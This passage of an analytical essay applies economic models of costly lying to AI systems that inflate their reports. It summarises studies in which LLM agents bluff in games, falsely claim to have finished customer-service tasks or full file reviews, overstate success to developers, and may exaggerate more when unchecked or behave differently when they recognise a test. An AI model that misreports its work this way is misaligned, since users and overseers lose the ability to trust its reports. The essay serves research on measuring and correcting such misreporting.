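In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents competed for resources and could announce which rival they would attack next. Some announced one thing and did another even when the instructions did not permit lying. Explicit permission made deception more frequent. The increase came mainly from bluffs and attacks on a rival other than the one named, and less from attacks on a player the agent had promised to leave alone. Agents lied less when they could see the true state of the shared resource. It is hard to attribute these changes to any one cause, because the game was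 complex and the researchers had deliberately misinformed the agents about how the resource worked.

### Claims that nobody can check

The second view predicts that a model will exaggerate more when no one can check its claims. *Verification Required* (2026) tested this by comparing a cheap-talk game, in which senders could claim anything, with games that limited false claims. Senders fabricated and exaggerated much more in the cheap-talk game.

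Detection also affected the models' relative success. A Kimi model did well as a sender in the smaller version of the game by fabricating and exaggerating aggressively. In the larger version, fabrications were detected and penalized more often, and a Grok model that had trailed the Kimi model came out ahead.

This fits the second view, but the first view would also predict it if checks add to a lying cost that training has already created. The total cost would then be k + qK, where k is the cost created by training, q is the chance of detection and K is the penalty. Models would lie less under checks on either view, but the views differ on how much restraint remains when q is zero.

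The adviser benchmark gives a rough answer for that case, because its prompts mentioned no check or penalty. If the models expected the reader to believe them, an inflation of exactly b means that k was zero. If they expected the reader to discount their reports, k may have been higher. Researchers could measure the two parts of the cost separately by telling models first that the reader believes every report, and then that somebody will check one report in ten.

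## When a reader can correct for inflation

In the lying-cost model, a reader who knows the ratio b/k can recover the truth by subtracting it from the report. But a new AI system doesn't reveal its bias, b, or its reluctance to misreport, k. Suppose a reader knows only that a system inflates its reports by either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. A report of 0.8 could mean that a method is worth 0.7 or 0.5.

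If all true values are equally likely and the report is far from the ends of the scale, the reader does best to act on 0.6. That is wrong by 0.1 either way, so the expected squared error is 0.01, about 50 times as large as in the earlier example, where the reader knew the margin.

The system's response to the reader's uncertainty reduces the error. Suppose k = 1 and the two margins come from biases of 0.1 and 0.3. A reader who can't tell which bias the system has subtracts 0.2 from every report. By the earlier formula, (s + b)/(1 + k), a system with the smaller bias then inflates by 0.15, to offset a discount that is too large for it, and a system with the larger bias inflates by only 0.25. A report of 0.8 now means 0.65 or 0.55, so the expected squared error falls to 0.0025. The average inflation is still 0.2, so the reader has no reason to change the discount.

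Readers can still rank the methods that one system evaluates, because it inflates every score by the same amount. Comparing scores from different systems is riskier. If one system inflates scores by 0.25 and another by 0.15, a reported 0.8 from the first means 0.55 and a reported 0.75 from the second means 0.60, so the method with the lower reported score is better.

### How much weight a report deserves

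When inflation varies unpredictably, subtracting its average is not enough. A very high report is more likely than an ordinary one to come from a system that inflates a lot, so the reader should also move their estimate by less than the full difference between reports. If V is the variance of the true values and U is the variance of the inflation, the best straight-line rule gives the report a weight of

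w = V / (V + U).

Suppose methods have an average soundness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so V = 0.04. If inflation is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal chance, its variance is U = 0.01, and the weight on the report is V/(V + U) = 0.8. The average report is 0.7, so a report of 0.9 is 0.2 above average and should raise the reader's estimate by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, from 0.5 to 0.66. Subtracting the average inflation from the report would have given an estimate of 0.7.

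Economists have studied this problem in human reporting. In a model by Fischer and Verrecchia (2000), only a company's manager knows how much he wants a high share price. In Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019), senders privately know how well they can game a signal. In both cases, the reader cannot tell how much of a high report reflects the facts and how much is inflation.

To see the effect of higher stakes in the first kind of model, suppose a system gains g for each unit by which the reader's action rises, and only the system knows g. If the reader gives reports a weight of w, each unit of exaggeration gains the system gw. With a lying cost of k(m − t)², the system therefore inflates by gw/(2k). The table assumes that true values and g both follow bell curves, that the scale has no ends, and that V = 0.04. At ordinary stakes, inflation would have a standard deviation of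 0.2 if readers gave reports full weight.

| Stakes | Standard deviation of inflation | Weight on the report | Reader's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| No report | – | – | 0.040 |

When readers know the system's bias and the scale has no ceiling, higher stakes hurt only the system. When readers don't know the bias, higher stakes also magnify the differences between systems, so readers learn less.

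### Readers who believe what they read

Some readers don't correct for inflation. In Kartik's account, a chance q of meeting such a reader acts like a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q), measured from the sender's ideal, t + b. The sender therefore reports t + b + b/k, which inflates the truth by b/q in total. This is the solution that Kartik and colleagues derive for an unbounded scale.

Sophisticated readers subtract b/q and act on the truth, while credulous readers act on the inflated number. The table gives the results for b = 0.1 and a true value of 0.5.

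| Chance of a credulous reader, q | Equivalent k | Inflation | Credulous reader's action | Average squared error, all readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.10 |

Credulous readers do worse when they are rarer, because the sender has less reason to avoid misleading them too far. This raises the average error across all readers, even though fewer readers make errors.

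Subtracting a fixed amount from every claim doesn't protect readers if the sender knows the amount. Kartik and colleagues also allow for partly credulous readers, who suspect exaggeration but don't work out how much to expect. Their solution implies that if these readers always subtract 0.1, the sender adds another 0.1 and still misleads them by b/q.

The sender's loss also depends on whether it faces one reader or many. A single reader may be credulous, so the sender risks pushing the action past its own ideal, and its average loss is b²(1/q − 1), or 0.03 when q is 0.25. If the sender faces a crowd and cares only about the average response, it can choose an inflation at which the credulous readers' overreaction makes up for the sophisticated readers' discount. The average response is then exactly t + b, and the sender loses nothing, however few credulous readers there are.

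Regulators have a reason to act when some investors don't discount analysts' reports for bias. If every investor discounted them correctly, a bank would gain by separating its research from its underwriting, because its bias would only make its reports less useful. A bank that can mislead some investors may prefer to keep the conflict of interest. Kartik and colleagues suggest that mandatory separation would protect credulous investors without harming the others. If the same holds for AI systems, a developer has less reason to remove bias from a system that advises the public than from one that advises only experts.

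### Private reference points

So far, each system's reports have moved one for one with the true value. They may not if lying costs depend on each sender's private reference point, as in Jeremy Bertomeu's *Private Languages*. His examples include an analyst's own valuation model and an auditor's internal score. For an AI system, the reference point might be whatever standard of soundness it absorbed in training.

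In the version with exact solutions, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and reference points are scattered around them. The sender wants the reader to take an action b above the true value, and gives equal weight to its reporting cost and its interest in the action. The table shows how much the reader should change their action for each one-unit change in the report, and how much the report reduces the reader's expected squared error.

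| Standard deviation of the reference points around the truth | Weight on the report | Reduction in the reader's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 28% |

The bias appears nowhere in the table because the reader knows it and subtracts its effect.

Lowering the reporting cost makes these reports more informative. When reference points have a standard deviation of 1, the reports reduce error by 99 per cent instead of 72 if the cost is cut to a tenth. As in *Truth and Deception*, a sender that is freer to depart from its reference point passes on less of the error but exaggerates more. With a bias of 0.1, the same cut raises average inflation from 0.06 to 0.91, and cutting the cost to a hundredth would raise it to about 9.9.

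With no lying cost, the game becomes cheap talk and the information is lost. Bertomeu proves that this sudden loss of information occurs generally in such models, provided the sender's own interest in higher actions grows with the true value. A reader can therefore learn almost everything from a system that is only slightly reluctant to misreport, but only by knowing its reporting rule and applying a very large correction. The result also assumes that the scale has enough room for the inflation, which a score between 0 and 1 does not.

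Private reference points would also remove the gap that the lying-cost model predicts just below a perfect score. Systems that know the same facts would report different numbers, and their reports together would leave no number in the middle of the scale unused. So a laboratory that found no gap could not conclude that its systems had no lying cost.

### Learning the discount from checked claims

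To estimate how much a system inflates its reports, a laboratory would pick some of the system's evaluations at random, check how sound the evaluated methods really are, and fit a line that predicts true soundness from reported soundness. The slope of the line estimates how much weight the reports deserve, and its height reflects the average inflation. The laboratory should fit reports at the top of the scale separately, because the amount of inflation is not constant there.

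The line is a safer correction than the average gap between report and truth. If the laboratory checks only methods with high reported scores, many of them will be methods whose scores the system inflated unusually heavily, so the average gap will overstate the usual inflation. Choosing methods by their reported scores does not distort the line in this way.

More checks help the laboratory estimate the average inflation, but they don't reduce the unpredictable part. Suppose the gaps between reports and facts have a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 checks, uncertainty about the average gap adds about 0.0004 to the laboratory's expected squared error on the next report, and the unpredictable part adds 0.01.

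The estimate also goes out of date quickly if the system responds to the reader's discount, as it did in the earlier example with k = 1. The laboratory would then have to measure again each time it changed the discount. A model with fixed weights may not adjust in this way, but later versions trained on how readers responded could.

The main objection is that some claims can't be checked, and if a system exaggerates less where graders might catch it, its record on checked claims will understate its exaggeration on the rest. Suppose a laboratory measures an inflation of 0.1 on checkable claims, where k = 1, and subtracts 0.1 from every report. On claims with no chance of detection, k = 0 and the system inflates by 0.2, so the laboratory overrates the methods they describe by 0.1. The system's bias may also be larger on these claims, which would increase the error.

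A laboratory could test whether inflation depends on the chance of detection. It could tell the system that it will check half of one batch of reports, a tenth of another and a hundredth of a third, and then secretly check them all. If inflation stayed the same across the batches, the laboratory would have some basis for applying its discount to claims it cannot check. If inflation rose as the chance of detection fell, the laboratory could at least measure how fast. The test would work only if the system treated the stated chances as real, and a system that had learned to recognise tests might not.

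### Claimed and verified success

Researchers have not run that experiment. The closest evidence on inflated AI reports outside games comes from several 2026 studies that compare what AI agents claim to have done with what they did. Most of the claims are simply that a task is finished, so the studies show how often agents exaggerate more clearly than how much.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 attempts at customer-service tasks by agents from eight model families. A program checked the final state of the database to see whether each task had succeeded. In 616 of 1,730 failures, the agent falsely claimed success. It might, for example, tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database held no record of it. Hand labels on 200 failures matched the automatic labels 91.5 per cent of the time.

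The last column estimates how much a reader should trust a claim of success, assuming that agents claimed every real success. It leaves out failures with an ambiguous closing message.

| Type of task | Verified successes | Failures | Failures claimed as successes | Chance that a claim of success is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | 45% | 89% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | 47% | 88% |
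| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 3% | 99.6% |

In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. A reader who used those tasks to learn how far to trust agents would expect about one false claim in 240, but would find about one in nine on the airline tasks. The objection predicts this gap if agents exaggerate less when somebody can check. Advani cautions that one such type of task is not enough to isolate the cause. The customer could also have told the agent that the problem remained, which would have corrected an honest mistake as well as deterred a false claim.

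No single discount would suit every agent either, because the share of failures that agents claimed as successes ranged from 13 to 79 per cent across model families.

Readers could look for signs of exaggeration in the agent's work instead. Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, because they tended to judge a task complete when the agent ended with confident language. A simple program that learned word patterns from checked cases scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. A laboratory could also use verified outcomes to learn a correction for checkable claims.

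Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to do long but feasible reviews of documents or code, and checked each agent's action log to see which files it had opened. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8 per cent of those runs it falsely claimed a full review, in 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6 per cent it admitted the gap.

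Only 366 runs covered every file, while 409 falsely claimed to. Even if every complete run said it was complete, fewer than half of all such claims would be true. False claims were about as common among agents that had read less than a tenth of the material as among those that had read nearly all of it. Because these agents claimed full coverage instead of adding a steady margin to the share they had read, readers could tell little from the claim about how much an agent had missed.

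The gaps in review mattered because the researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their readers knew to look further.

The models exaggerated in different ways. When Grok-4.6 had left files unread, it falsely claimed a full review in 9.8 per cent of cases and did not mention the gap in 65.9 per cent. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 73.6 per cent and did not mention the gap in 1.9 per cent. A test that counted only false statements would rate Grok-4.6 as much more honest than Claude Fable 5, as the fourth view predicts.

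Honesty training does not appear to have solved the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI reported reducing false claims in its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet 93.6 per cent of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. The study had no version of these models without honesty training, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

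Evidence from ordinary use is less extreme. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from agents to software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent of them. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3 per cent overstated the success of the work.

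When such reports are wrong, they tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building and improving other agents, and it checks the builders' final reports against records of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them. A reader would not have needed to correct the unfavourable reports, just as an admission that a method is unsound is credible in the models.

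### Overconfidence and misreporting

An inflated report may also be an honest mistake, a possibility that the economic models leave out. In one case collected by Yang, He and colleagues, an agent changed a program to create some missing database tables and said that this would fix the user's errors. The errors continued, and the agent re-examined its code only after the user complained. It then found that the code discarded every instruction for creating a table. The agent had done real work, and nothing in the exchange shows that it knew the work had failed.

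Researchers can narrow the possible explanations for a false claim by comparing it with the information the agent had. Smyth and colleagues count a claim as false only if the agent's own record contradicts it, as when the agent says it read a file it never opened. Ignorance of the outside world can't explain such a claim, though the agent may have lost track of its own actions. *AgentSWE* likewise does not count a report of successful testing as unsupported just because the finished agent later fails a test its builder never saw.

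A reader who wants only the best estimate can subtract the average error on checked claims without knowing its cause. The cause matters when the reader applies the same discount to unchecked claims. Honest overconfidence doesn't depend on the chance of being caught, so a discount for it is more likely to carry over, though it may not if the unchecked claims are harder to judge. A discount for deliberate misreporting may fail for that reason and also because unchecked claims carry no penalty for misreporting.

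The experiment with varying chances of detection would help separate overconfidence from misreporting. Misreporting should respond to both the chance of detection and the reward for success, while overconfidence should stay the same if the agent works equally hard. Researchers could also ask the agent for a private estimate with nothing at stake and compare it with the report, although an agent that misreports in one might also misreport in the other.

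### What a second adviser adds

A reader who can't estimate a system's inflation could ask a second adviser, but this may not help if misreporting has no cost. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) points out that the reader can always ignore the second adviser, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful, so the outcome is the same as with one adviser. This can't happen when misreporting has a cost, because an ignored adviser would tell the truth to avoid the cost, and the reader would then have reason to listen. The size of the cost still limits how well two advisers can discipline each other.

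Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, analysed two advisers who know the same facts, want opposite decisions and bear a cost for misreporting. The reader must choose between two options, such as adopting a method or rejecting it. Some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the reader always decides correctly, but these require the reader's beliefs to jump implausibly after small changes in the reports.

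In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, the reader learns the true value only with some probability. Each adviser sometimes reports exactly and sometimes exaggerates. If their reports match, or differ but recommend the same decision, the reader learns the true value. If they recommend different decisions, the reader knows that at least one adviser is misreporting and has to weigh the reports by the advisers' incentives and lying costs. When the advisers are evenly matched, the reader follows the one with the more extreme report.

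For example, suppose a laboratory adopts methods worth more than 0.5. One adviser gains 0.09 from adoption and the other gains 0.09 from rejection, and a lie costs either of them the square of its size. If the method is worth 0.7, the opponent of adoption would have to report less than 0.3 to outweigh an honest report of 0.7. That lie would cost more than 0.16, which exceeds the 0.09 gain, so both advisers tell the truth. If the method is worth 0.6, a report just below 0.4 would cost the opponent only about 0.04, so the lie is sometimes worth trying. Both advisers are honest about methods worth more than 0.65 or less than 0.35, and the reader can be misled only about those in between. If lying cost one-quarter as much, this range would be twice as wide.

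These results depend on the advisers having opposed interests. No cited source studies two AI systems that share a bias, but comparing their reports probably would not reveal it. If both inflate by 0.1, then by the earlier arithmetic both will report 0.6 for a method worth 0.5. Consulting models from different companies may not help, because in the adviser benchmark, models from several companies added almost exactly the same margin when given the same bias.

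Averaging the reports of two systems with the same training could still reduce the errors they don't share. Suppose each system's inflation has a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently, the inflation in their average report has a variance of 0.005. If their inflation has a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.009, and even with a hundred such systems it would stay above 0.008. In the example where true values have a variance of 0.04, the weight on the average report would rise from 0.80 for one system to 0.89 for two independent ones, but only to 0.82 for two with the 0.8 correlation.

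A laboratory might do better to give the second system an opposing interest, for instance by rewarding it for flaws it finds in the method. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments suggest that too large a reward would teach it to report flaws that aren't there. Vaccari's model would then apply only if both systems had some reluctance to misreport, including about claims the laboratory cannot check.
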